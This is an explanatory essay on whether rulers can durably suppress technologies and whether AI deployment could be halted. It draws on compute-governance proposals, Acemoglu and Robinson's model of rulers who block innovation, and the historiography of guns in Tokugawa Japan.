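# Durable suppression of technology by ruling elites, and whether AI deployment could be halted

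## What does it mean to suppress a technology, and what would a halt to AI deployment be?

Those in power suppress a technology when they deliberately keep people from developing or using it even though it works. Rulers have done this to weapons, machines and means of communication. Juma (2016) observed that governments sometimes ban new technologies outright, even ones that could bring far-reaching benefits. The group behind such a ban is a ruling elite, the few people who hold decisive power in a state or control a resource that everyone else needs.

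Artificial intelligence (AI) has elites of both kinds. A few governments could outlaw it in most of the places where companies build it, and a fairly small number of people run the firms that make the chips, own the data centres and train the leading models. If those governments or those people decided that nobody should use AI, could they stop its use, and would the halt still be in force a generation later? Whether a halt is feasible is a separate question from whether it would be wise.

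### Full halts, reserved use and durability

The best-known case of suppression is probably Tokugawa Japan, where the shoguns are usually said to have kept firearms in check for about 250 years. Rulers who suppress a technology may give it up themselves or keep it while restricting its use by others, and these are quite different arrangements.

In a full halt, nobody uses the technology, including the rulers. Weather warfare is an example. The United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to wash out enemy supply routes, but a 1977 convention banned hostile weather modification by all its members, including the United States and the Soviet Union. In reserved use, rulers keep the technology and deny it to others. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, five states keep nuclear weapons and the other members promise not to acquire them.

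A government attempting a full halt to AI would close every chatbot and also switch off the models in its own ministries and armed forces. If it closed the chatbots but left its intelligence service with a working model, it would be reserving the use of AI for itself. Citizens might not be able to tell which policy they were living under. Reserved use would be easier to reverse, because the chips, staff and models would remain in working order and a later ruler could restore public access with a single decision.

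A halt is durable if it lasts about 25 years and outlasts the leaders who imposed it. The 25-year threshold is a working definition, and 20 or 30 years would serve about as well. The condition about leaders matters more, because a long-lived autocrat can keep almost any ban in force for a few decades, even one that would end without him. The weather convention meets both conditions, since it took effect in 1978 and the leaders who concluded it left office long ago. No halt to AI could meet the definition before the 2050s, so there is no direct evidence, and any estimate has to rely on what happened to other technologies.

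### A ban is one fact and disuse is another

Whether a technology was banned and whether people used it are separate questions. People in England built no mechanised sawmills for a very long time because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. American export rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still carry some there. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats smuggling as a particular concern because smuggled chips may leave no trace in the financial and supply-chain records that investigators rely on. The text of a decree is therefore weak evidence about use. Records of workshops, imports, inventories and prosecutions are better evidence, where they exist.

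Disuse is equally weak evidence of suppression. Around 1900, electric cars had a share of the American market comparable to that of petrol cars, then lost it without any ban because buyers preferred petrol. A technology that fails because of cost or lack of demand has not been suppressed in any useful sense. The test is whether people would have used the technology, at the price it then had, if the authorities had not intervened. Often nobody can say with confidence. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive and dangerous, and officials had both reasons to cancel them.

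The historical record also hides some cases of restraint and exaggerates others. Projects that were quietly dropped are much less well known than weapons that were built, so lists of known cases probably undercount restraint. In hindsight, people also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, which hides some real decisions to hold back. But a ruler who banned something unprofitable can get credit for a halt that market forces would have caused anyway.

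The counterfactual is unusually clear for AI, because the technology works well enough that very large numbers of people choose to use it, and many of them pay for it. If its use collapsed after a ban, few people would attribute that to lack of interest.

### How people build and run an AI model

What a halt would have to stop depends on how AI models are built. A current AI model is a very large network of simple processing units with adjustable connections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its development as a series of stages. In the training stage, developers build the model by feeding it enormous quantities of text, images or other data, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes a mistake. The main part of this training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised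 chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers then refine the model with further training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

All this produces a file of numbers called weights, which are the final strengths of the connections. The weights are in effect the model, so anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run it. The file is small for what it cost to make. Barnett puts the weights of the top freely available models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

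Inference is the running of a finished model, as when a chatbot plans someone's trip. Training and inference both take compute, meaning processing power and the chips and data centres that supply it, but training takes far more. Barnett's figures are 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model and a single cluster of a few GPUs to run it. However, inference takes more compute with newer "reasoning" models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and far more when a model serves millions of people at once.

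Developers also choose who gets the weights. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own or rented servers, and users send requests and receive answers. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, modify and run, and it cannot recall the copies.

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether the users are the public, firms or government officials. It does not require publication. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI companies also deploy systems internally, and that outsiders know little about these systems.

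### Building, releasing and running

A government that wanted to "halt AI" might want to stop the building of new models, the release of models to outsiders, or the running of existing models. The proposals now under discussion are mostly about building new models.

Barnett describes a halt in detail. States would forbid any training run above a set amount of compute and gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory onwards, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let other states check their compliance. Existing models would keep running because, Barnett argues, they are not catastrophically dangerous, and letting people keep them makes the halt less demanding politically and materially.

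The leading laboratories have begun to discuss something milder. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures on how well successive OpenAI models predict text, as a possible measure for pacing the whole industry. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with the same data for Anthropic. As Kaplan summarizes it, Pachocki's idea is that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring what AI does. These limits would apply to future models, and neither they nor Barnett's regime would remove the chatbots people already use.

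A halt on release would let developers train models but not give outsiders access to them. Only the developers would have to comply, and there are few of them at the frontier. But the halt would cover only models that are still private, and it would amount to reserved use, because the developer, and perhaps its government, could still use those models fully.

Running is the hardest of the three to stop, mainly because it needs much less hardware than training. A frontier training run needs a huge installation that draws a great deal of power, while inference can happen almost anywhere. If "a few GPUs" means eight, a training cluster of 10,000 chips could be split into 1,250 machines, each able in principle to run the model that the whole cluster was needed to train. Inspectors who can find a few dozen giant data centres may be unable to find every eight-chip machine in a basement or a university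 department. Barnett concludes that controlling inference is substantially harder than controlling training, and that if a dangerous model already existed, containing it might prove prohibitively difficult.

Inspectors also could not treat the presence of a chip as proof of a breach, because GPUs render video games and run scientific simulations too. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could power down their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would be simple to check, but it would stop everything else the chips were doing. A halt on running models, unlike a halt on building them, would also take away something that people already have and that firms have reorganised their work around. Copies of open-weight models already on private disks are a further problem.

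A determined group that controlled the major data centres could probably end the great majority of AI use quickly. Most people use models through a company's servers, and the company can withdraw a model from all its users at once. A service for hundreds of millions of people also needs data centres that nobody can hide. Any remaining use would be slow, scattered and secret. That may be enough for a ruler who wants AI out of offices, schools and newspapers. It would still fall short of a full halt, and it would not reassure a ruler who fears what one hidden group might do with one capable model.

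### The position in late 2026

Any halt would have to stop a technology that is already very widely used. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its products had passed one billion active users and two million businesses, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December, ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item citing Bloomberg.

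The laboratories also have unreleased models. Anthropic's data include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores markedly higher than the company's best released model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). OpenAI's data also include an internal model, which *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) leaves out of its trend line.

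Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three to seven months, depending on the measure. On December 3, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on the length of task a model can handle, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months on cybersecurity skills. Raschka compares only publicly available models, so the gap with the laboratories' private models is presumably larger.

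What a halt could cover therefore depends on when it is ordered. An order given in December 2026 could still cover the strongest models, since only their makers have the weights, barring theft. But it would come too late to keep the public from obtaining models roughly as good as the best of the previous summer.

### Four tests for any halt

Shogunal gun laws, arms treaties and a possible shutdown of data centres have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them comparable.

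1. What was stopped? A ban may cover manufacture, sale, ownership or one particular use. The weather convention forbids hostile use and leaves farmers free to seed clouds for rain. For AI the choice is between building, releasing and running.
2. Who kept access? If the rulers or their soldiers did, the case is one of reserved use, and it says little about whether an elite can renounce a technology that would help it.
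3. How long did it hold? The count should start when use actually fell, which may be well after the decree or may never have happened, and it should stop when use returned, even if the law stayed in place.
4. What ended it? Foreign pressure, a new ruler, smuggling and plain profit are different causes, and each points to something the halt had depended on. Where a halt is still in force, the question becomes what keeps it there, and whether AI has anything similar.

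## Why would rulers block a technology that makes their country richer?

A ruler who lives on taxes has reason to want rich subjects. If a new machine raises output by a fifth, the same tax rate brings in a fifth more revenue. This is as true of a tyrant as of a benevolent king, because a tyrant also wants more to take. A ruler who blocks a useful technology therefore seems to be giving up revenue.

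Some rulers have blocked technology that would have made their countries richer. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) starts from this puzzle and from the economic historian Paul Bairoch's figures on industrial output per head. On a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100, Britain rose from 10 in 1750 to 64 in 1860. Over the same period Russia rose from 6 to 8 and Austria-Hungary from 7 to 11, under governments that distrusted factories and held back railways. By 1860 those governments could see what was happening in Britain, so ignorance probably explains little of the gap.

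Economists have offered three main explanations: lobbying by people whose incomes depend on the old technology, fear of unrest among workers displaced by machines, and the ruler's fear of losing power.

### Producers who stand to lose income

A new technique usually ruins somebody, such as a guild that loses its craft, a monopolist who loses customers, or skilled workers whose skills no longer sell. Each of them loses a great deal while each consumer gains little, so the losers have more reason to organise and press the government for protection. Acemoglu and Robinson credit Simon Kuznets with first discussing this idea in 1968 and Mancur Olson and Joel Mokyr with developing it. Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott, and separately Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull, turned it into formal models.

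One possible explanation is that groups who would lose income from a new technology block it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, call this the economic-losers hypothesis and doubt that it explains much. They find few cases in which such groups stopped a major economic change. The Luddites, English textile workers who attacked the machines that were replacing them, are the best-known group that tried, and they failed.

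Their other objection is that a group strong enough to block a technology should also be strong enough to let it in and tax it. They show this with a monopolist who controls the government and faces a rival with a better method. If the monopolist is certain to stay in power and the rival's method is sufficiently better, taxing the rival brings in more than the monopolist's own profits did, so the monopolist has no reason to block the new method.

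The objection assumes that rulers can tax the gains efficiently. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, accepts that powerful people do block improvements for economic reasons when they cannot. One of his cases is nineteenth-century South Africa, where European colonists took land from prospering Black farmers, partly because successful farmers would not work for low wages on European farms and in European mines. Losing the land made the farmers poor and gave the colonists the cheap labour they wanted.

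Lobbying also wins milder restrictions. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, cites research that attributes growing concentration in American industry mainly to established firms lobbying for longer patents and for licensing rules that keep newcomers out. These measures slow competitors, but the technology stays in use, often by the firms that lobbied. Economic loss therefore seems a weak explanation for a full halt unless the people who stand to lose also rule the country.

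### Rulers who fear the unemployed

The best-known name for the second explanation comes from *The Technology Trap*, a 2019 book by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey. Frey argued that before the Industrial Revolution, machines that replaced workers offered rulers modest gains and a real danger of riots. Rulers therefore tended to side with the workers against the machines, which kept economies poor. In his account, Britain escaped when merchants and manufacturers gained political power and competition between states made falling behind more dangerous than riots.

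There is good evidence that rulers had this worry. The historian Christopher Hill described the official attitude to industrial advance in early seventeenth-century England as "hostile, or at best indifferent", and listed unemployment, vagabondage and social unrest among officials' fears. Acemoglu and Robinson quote him in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2000), a longer working-paper version of the 2006 article.

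But displaced workers seldom had votes or offices. They could influence a ruler only by frightening him, and whether they succeeded depended on how secure he felt. The British government crushed the Luddites. The technology trap is therefore nearly a special case of the third explanation, in which rulers worry about keeping power. The main difference is who threatens the ruler. Frey's workers are dangerous because the technology has ruined them, whereas in the cases that interest Acemoglu and Robinson, the danger often comes from people whom the technology has made richer or brought together in cities.

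### Rulers who fear losing power

The third explanation, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the political replacement effect, is that rulers block a useful innovation because it makes their own removal more likely. They reach this explanation by elimination. People who would lose income but have no power cannot block a technology, and people who expect to keep their power can take a share of the gains instead of blocking it. That leaves people who have power and expect to lose it because of the technology.

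A ruler may block a technology that threatens his power because nobody can credibly promise to pay him for giving it up. The technology creates enough new wealth to compensate him and still leave everyone else better off, but he knows that once he gives up power, the people who hold it will have no reason to keep paying him. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, this commitment problem is why people who would lose political power are a stronger obstacle than people who would lose only income. Acemoglu quotes Friedrich von Gentz, a Habsburg official who did not want the masses to become well-off and independent: "How could we otherwise rule over them?"

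Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several ways in which a new technology could weaken a ruler.

- It can enrich a rival group, such as factory owners, who then spend their money on a contest for power.
- It can make trouble harder to predict. Suppose a ruler has 12,000 soldiers and knows that three of his twelve provinces are restive. He can put 4,000 men in each. If new industries might cause unrest anywhere, he has only 1,000 men per province.
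- It can destroy the conditions that suited him. A ruler who has survived for years has shown that he can handle the existing society, and that tells us little about how he would manage in a different one.

Acemoglu and Robinson support the political explanation over the economic one with the case of British landowners, who kept their political power and did not resist industrialisation, although it eventually lowered the value of their land. But Acemoglu and Robinson also note that British land rents rose during the first half of the nineteenth century and fell only from the 1870s, so the landowners were not yet losing money in the decades when resistance might have worked. The landowners' acceptance of the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which ended the protection of British grain, is better evidence because repeal went against their interests.

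### The model, step by step

The 2006 model has a ruler, a population of citizens and an endless supply of challengers. In each period events run as follows.

1. The ruler adopts or refuses a technology that multiplies output by α. Adoption costs nothing.
2. Chance sets the price, as a share of output, that citizens would pay to replace him. The price can be negative, for instance if he is so incompetent that removing him is a gain.
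3. The citizens keep him or install a challenger. A challenger who takes over always adopts the technology, because he already holds power for that period and wants the revenue.
4. Whoever is in power collects taxes.

If the ruler has adopted the technology, the citizens have it whether he stays or goes, so they replace him only if the change of ruler itself turns out to benefit them. If he has refused, a challenger would bring them the technology, so they will replace him even if the change itself loses them up to α − 1, the amount the technology adds to output.

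The price is equally likely to fall anywhere in a band one unit wide, centred on μ if the ruler adopts the technology and on γμ if he refuses. Here μ measures how entrenched he is, and γ, which is at least 1, measures how much security he gives up by innovating. His chance of surviving is therefore ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he refuses. The function P keeps these probabilities between 0 and 1.

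A deposed ruler gets nothing. A ruler who survives takes a fixed share of output, so his position is worth α times as much with the technology. He adopts it if

α · P[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)].

The left side is the ruler's chance of staying in power with the technology, multiplied by the larger prize, and the right side is his chance of staying in power without it. The term α − 1 counts against a ruler who refuses the technology, because citizens are more willing to remove someone who withholds something valuable.

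For example, a technology might raise output by 20% (α = 1.2), and a ruler might be three times as entrenched if he refuses it (γ = 3).

| Entrenchment μ | Survival if he adopts | Multiplied by 1.2 | Survival if he refuses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | adopts |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 | adopts |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | refuses |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | refuses |
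| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 | refuses |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.00 | adopts |

The ruler refuses the technology only when μ lies between about 0.17 and 0.33. Below that range, refusing either makes him no safer or adds too little safety to be worth the lost revenue. Above it, he is likely enough to survive the change that the extra revenue is worth the risk. The upper limit exists because once refusing makes him completely safe, further entrenchment only raises his chance of surviving the change.

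In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, politicians in the nineteenth-century United States had a weak hold on power because they had to compete for office, while rulers in Britain and later Germany were secure. They place Russia and Austria-Hungary in between.

"Very secure" here refers to μ, the security a ruler would still have after allowing the technology, whereas outsiders see the security he has now. The ruler in the table with μ = 0.25 looks very secure to them because he is in no danger as long as he refuses the technology. He blocks it because allowing it would make him less secure.

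In the basic model, a halt ends when the ruler falls, because every successful challenger adopts the technology on taking power. The challenger then becomes an incumbent with the same incentives and refuses the next improvement. Incumbents can therefore go on blocking forever while technology still advances at each change of ruler. An heir who inherits his father's position is better thought of as the same incumbent, so a dynasty could keep a halt going for generations. The halt fails if a rival faction takes over, so surviving such a takeover is one of the tests of a durable halt.

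### Other income from office, and foreign enemies

Rulers also receive benefits that do not grow with the economy, such as feudal dues, income from land, or the enjoyment of rank. Acemoglu and Robinson's model includes a fixed rent of this kind that the ruler receives only while in power. The rent makes the ruler more likely to block a technology, because the technology puts all of the rent at risk without increasing it.

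For example, the ruler with μ = 0.40 adopts new technology if he has no fixed rents. If he looks only one period ahead, he refuses it once his fixed rents exceed four-fifths of his tax revenue. But as technology accumulates, tax revenue grows while the rents stay the same, so even sitting rulers may eventually stop blocking. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this may take a very long time.

A foreign enemy gives a ruler a reason to adopt the technology. Suppose a hostile state has δ times the home country's technology, and φ measures how dangerous that state is. A ruler who adopts escapes invasion with probability P[α/(φδ)], and one who refuses escapes with probability P[1/(φδ)]. The threat of invasion multiplies each side of the earlier condition by the matching probability.

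In peacetime, the ruler with μ = 0.25 refuses because adopting is worth 0.90 to him and refusing is worth 1.00. Under a threat of invasion with φδ = 2, his chance of escaping invasion is 0.6 if he adopts and 0.5 if he refuses. Multiplying by these chances gives 0.54 for adopting and 0.50 for refusing, so he adopts. With these values of α and γ, a threat of that size eliminates the blocking range, so every ruler adopts, however entrenched he is. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Russia's rulers began to build railways in earnest only after defeat in the Crimean War.

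By the same arithmetic, one state's halt can depend on another's. Suppose two rival states have equal technology, each ruler has μ = 0.25, and φ is 1. While both refuse the new technology, neither can invade the other, and both rulers prefer to keep refusing. If one adopts, its technology becomes 1.2 times the other's. Adopting is then worth 0.90 to the second ruler and refusing 0.83, so the second ruler adopts too. A change of ruler in one country could therefore end the halt in both. Acemoglu and Robinson do not work through this case, but it follows from their formula.

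Foreign danger does not always overcome domestic resistance to reform. In 1792 and 1793 the Ottoman sultan Selim III began military, fiscal and economic reforms, partly because he feared Russia. The janissaries, a privileged military corps, joined with other established groups and deposed him in 1807. Selim had judged the foreign threat correctly, but he was removed for acting on it, as a more cautious sultan would have feared.

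### What if the technology is worth far more than 20%?

Many people expect much larger gains from AI than 20%. In the basic model, larger gains make blocking rarer, and a ruler never blocks a technology that at least doubles output (α ≥ 2), because the left side of the condition is then at least 2 × ½ = 1 and the right side cannot exceed 1.

The result rests on one assumption, however. Since μ is never negative, a ruler who innovates always survives at least half the time. Acemoglu and Robinson chose the distribution to keep the algebra simple, and nothing in history guarantees a ruler even odds. Without that floor, the condition for blocking takes a more general form:

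a ruler blocks if α × (chance of survival with the technology) < (chance of survival without it).

A ruler who thinks he has a 10% chance of surviving with the technology and a 95% chance without it adopts it only if α exceeds 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5. He would reject a technology that made his country nine times as rich. This example is based on the model, but the two percentages are invented.

In the general form, even a ruler who is perfectly safe without the technology blocks it only if his chance of surviving with it is below 1/α, which is 10% for a tenfold gain and 1% for a hundredfold gain. Enormous benefits therefore make blocking unlikely unless the ruler is nearly certain that he won't survive with the technology. If he is completely certain, no gain is large enough to stop him from blocking it.

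Acemoglu's 2025 version has no floor of one half but reaches a similar conclusion. The ruler compares a yearly gain with the discounted risk of losing power for good. Suppose he receives 100 a year now, would receive 150 with the technology, and would have 20 if he fell, with a 50% chance of falling. If he values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, the gain is 50 and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 130 = 58.5, so he refuses. If he valued it at only 0.7, the loss would be 45.5 and he would adopt. Patient rulers block more in this version because they care about all the later years out of office, whereas patience cancels out in the basic 2006 condition. If the technology increased his income tenfold and he would have nothing after falling, even a very patient ruler would refuse only if his chance of falling exceeded 90%.

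All these figures assume that the ruler's reward grows with output. The larger the part of his reward that is fixed, the less α matters. If fixed rents make up nearly everything he values, he will block any technology that noticeably lowers his chance of survival, however productive it is. A ruler who mainly wants to stay alive, or to pass the throne to his son, is in roughly this position. The people who control AI may or may not be, but the size of the economic gain would not by itself determine whether they block deployment.

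### Adopting the technology on the ruler's terms

The ruler in the 2006 model can only allow a new technology or block it. Real rulers have usually had a middle option, which Acemoglu describes in the lecture. The elite can try to monopolise the new opportunities, accepting a smaller gain in return for a smaller risk. He mentions Egypt, where generals became business owners. Acemoglu and Robinson describe something similar in Prussia, where before about 1850 the state was interested only in industry with military uses and was suspicious of the rest.

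In the last example, suppose that keeping the technology in trusted hands brings the ruler 130 a year instead of 150 and cuts his risk of falling from 50% to 10%. The gain is now 30 and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 110 = 9.9, so he prefers this to both outright refusal and free adoption. Reserved use will often suit a frightened ruler better than a full halt. He has reason to choose a full halt mainly when he doubts he can keep the technology in trusted hands, or when he fears the people holding it as much as he fears the public.

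### How well does the theory hold up?

*Testing the political replacement effect* (Leonida, Patti and Navarra, 2012) comes closest to a direct test. It used data on 102 countries from 1980 to 2005 and found strong support for the predicted pattern, in which governments facing either intense political competition or very little reform more than those in the middle. According to Reason's *Why Economic Backwardness Persists*, the study measured reform with an index of economic freedom and political competition with a 20-point scale from autocracy to democracy. Countries at greater risk of international violence also reformed more, as the model predicts. An educated population made no strong difference, although Acemoglu and Robinson expect it to discourage blocking.

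A second study, *Political competition and economic growth* (Leonida, Maimone Ansaldo Patti and Navarra, 2015), compared Acemoglu and Robinson's theory with a rival one by Besley and colleagues, in which more political competition is always better for growth. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fit data on 119 economies from 1980 to 2010 better.

*The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) found that hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, have incomes per head about 20% lower than either democracies or autocracies. The data cover about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024. This pattern is consistent with rulers blocking technology, but other explanations are possible. The paper cites McGuire and Olson's argument that competing elites plunder an economy because none of them bears the full cost of the damage. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita,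 Morrow and Siverson, 2001) argues more broadly that bad policy helps leaders stay in office under many non-democratic systems.

These studies don't test whether rulers block technologies. They measure market reform, growth and income, and a country can fall behind in all three without anyone forbidding a technology. According to Frey, Soviet leaders wanted computers and built a research city outside Moscow to get them, but officials in Moscow directed the work so closely that little experimentation was possible. A historian who looked only at the outcome might have suspected that the leaders had suppressed computing.

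Security is also hard to measure. A country's autocracy score describes its institutions and is a poor guide to whether its ruler would survive a particular innovation. Campos and colleagues find that autocracies last about 17 years on average and hybrid regimes almost 15, a small difference if autocrats are supposed to be more secure.

The historical cases have a similar weakness. China and the Ottoman Empire look like entrenched hierarchies, yet both resisted change. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers were secure only under the old arrangements, or were less secure than they looked, and they point to the number of sultans who were deposed or killed. Both replies are plausible, but if we infer that a ruler was insecure because he blocked something, the theory can explain almost any case. Acemoglu and Robinson say that their account of why Russia and Austria-Hungary differed from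 Britain and Germany is speculative, and they call for quantitative measures of competition and of elites' attitudes to technology.

Germany is a further difficulty for the model, which takes an elite's security as given. German landed aristocrats opposed industry in the first half of the nineteenth century and accepted it after they allied with the industrialists, so they had partly negotiated their own security. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that they would need a theory of how such coalitions form.

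For the study of halts, the most serious gap in the 2006 model is its assumption that blocking has no cost and always works. Once the ruler blocks a technology, nobody in the country uses it until someone replaces him. The simpler model from 2000 includes a cost of blocking, but a ruler who accepts that cost still always succeeds. The theory therefore explains only when rulers want a halt. It leaves out smugglers, disobedient officials and subjects who keep using the technology in secret, so a ruler with every reason to block a technology may still fail.

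## Did Tokugawa Japan give up the gun?

Historians of Japan mostly reject the claim that the country gave up the gun, because Japanese warriors and villagers kept guns throughout the period in which they supposedly abandoned them. The claim comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), in which Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that Japan adopted firearms, made them in great numbers and then went back to the sword. Perrin was thinking of nuclear weapons, and hoped that if one advanced country had put away its best weapon, others could too. Writers on arms control still cite the book as proof that a state can reverse a technology.

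### Perrin's account

In 1543 Portuguese traders landed on Tanegashima, a small island in the south of Japan, carrying matchlocks, guns in which a smouldering cord lights the powder. Japan was in the middle of a long civil war between regional lords, and its smiths were soon making copies by the thousand. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt 1979), a review of Perrin's book, reports that one army brought 10,000 gunners to a battle in 1575 and that Japan landed 40,000 in Korea about twenty years later. The first figure may be too high, since a history in the online library of the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, gives 3,000. Even that would make the gun an ordinary infantry weapon about thirty years after it arrived.

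Tokugawa Ieyasu won the civil war in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. His family held the office until 1868. The lords kept their own territories, called domains, but answered to the shogun. Perrin dates the retreat from guns to Ieyasu's time and attributes it largely to the resentment of the samurai, the hereditary warriors. They had spent their lives mastering the sword, bow and spear, and peasants with guns and little training could now kill them.

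*Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by the blogger lupusyonderboy, retells how the shogunate, the shogun's government, restricted the supply of guns. From 1607 gunsmiths had to move to one town, Nagahama, and get approval for every order. A commissioner approved almost no orders except the shogun's, and the shogun paid the smiths even when they made no guns, which gave them less reason to sell in secret. In 1673 the standing order was for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. For most of the eighteenth century the numbers were 35 and 250. At that rate, an average of about 143 guns a year, it would have taken 70 years to arm 10,000 men.

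But smiths elsewhere were still making guns. Those in the port of Sakai made 3,883 in 1653 alone, though their output had fallen to 500 a year or fewer by about 1700.

Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that, in Perrin's account, the shogunate abolished guns in effect, but nobody ever officially banned them. Perrin nevertheless thought that Japan had deliberately returned to a more primitive weapon. "It chose to do this, and it succeeded," he wrote (quoted in lupusyonderboy, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*).

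### Guns in the villages

Japanese historians have been publishing evidence against this account since the 1980s, mostly in Japanese. Enomoto's article *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) summarises their findings in English. Enomoto also mentions David L. Howell as one of the few historians outside Japan who have refuted Perrin's book.

Part of the dispute concerns an order from before the Tokugawa period, the "sword hunt" that Toyotomi Hideyoshi, then ruler of Japan, announced in 1588. Its first article required villagers to hand over swords, bows, spears, guns and all other weapons, and later writers have often treated it as the beginning of Japanese gun control. But the second article mentioned only long and short swords, and Enomoto reports that the order was meant mainly to stop villagers from carrying swords, which marked a man as a warrior. Officials let villagers keep guns for shooting boar,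 deer and other pests. In three areas near Hideyoshi's castle they seem to have banned firing guns, but even there people could own them.

Officials in the domains later counted the guns in their villages, and Enomoto gives several of the totals.

| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto domain (parts) | 1634 | 1,630 | |
| Kumamoto domain (parts) | 1641 | 2,173 | |
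| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | over 1,000 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 | |

Kumamoto's gun total rose by a third between 1634 and 1641, although Perrin claims the Japanese abandoned guns after 1637. Some of the rise may come from better counting, but it is hard to find any disarmament in these numbers. Shiiba had nearly one gun for every two households.

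Officials did confiscate guns they considered unnecessary. In Matsumoto, apparently during the survey in the table, they inspected 1,040 guns, took about 500 and left 540 with the villagers, who still had well over twice as many guns as the warriors had.

The aftermath of the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38 is even harder to reconcile with Perrin's account, because a government determined to disarm commoners would hardly have allowed the rebels' guns to be returned. About 14,000 villagers rose against their lords, and the government needed some 120,000 men and cannon to defeat them. Most of the rebels and their families died. One of the two lords then took 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his domain. The shogunate dismissed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and the lord it appointed in his place gave the guns back in 1639, immediately after taking office.

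The warriors kept their guns too. *Forgetting about the Gun* (Chinese Martial Studies, 2012), an essay on the dispute, says the shogunate periodically reminded the lords of their legal duty to store large numbers of muskets and drill their men in using them. The essay also claims that peasants were almost the only people who lost their connection with firearms, but the village counts contradict this.

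Some lords wanted more guns than the shogunate would allow. The lord of Sendai, a rich northern domain, secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo, one of the main gunmaking towns, to learn the trade. He set up a hidden gun works in his domain that stayed in production until the nineteenth century, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT).

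### What did change

After 1638 people in Japan very rarely fired guns at each other. In 1610 the shogunate had forbidden villagers to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land and water, and threatened to wipe out any village that disobeyed. Enomoto describes villages that owned hundreds of weapons but refrained from using them because they feared the government. Villagers who protested against their lords sometimes brought guns, but they fired them as signals. By the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate also generally prohibited lords from shooting at protesters unless the protesters used guns first.

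Guns in the villages became licensed tools. Farmers used them to scare or kill animals that ate the crops, and hunters used them for game. A farmer's gun legally belonged to the domain, which kept the register, but the village supervised it day to day. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish, and gave the gun to someone it trusted. Villagers sealed guns that were no longer in use and told the domain when one needed repair. Among the elite, guns became ceremonial. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how a gun's role ranged from tool to regalia, depending on who owned it.

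Military development in Japan slowed almost to a stop. European armies switched to the flintlock, which ignites powder with a spark instead of a burning cord. Dutch traders offered flintlock pistols to the shogun about a century after the first matchlocks arrived, but Perrin writes that the shogun "was simply not interested". The matchlock remained Japan's main firearm for more than three centuries, according to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*.

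### Peace, policy and isolation

Most of Perrin's critics think peace explains the change. The historian Conrad Totman, whom lupusyonderboy quotes, wrote that "Guns went out of style because war ended." Weapons are expensive to develop, and a ruler without enemies has better uses for the money. The history of the spear supports this explanation. It also fell into obscurity under the Tokugawa, although it had been a main battlefield weapon for centuries and no samurai thought it dishonourable. Chinese Martial Studies points out that the Qing dynasty used guns in its wars of expansion and knew about flintlocks, but chose not to invest in them once it was at peace. If peace was enough to stall gun development in China, Japan's case may need no special explanation.

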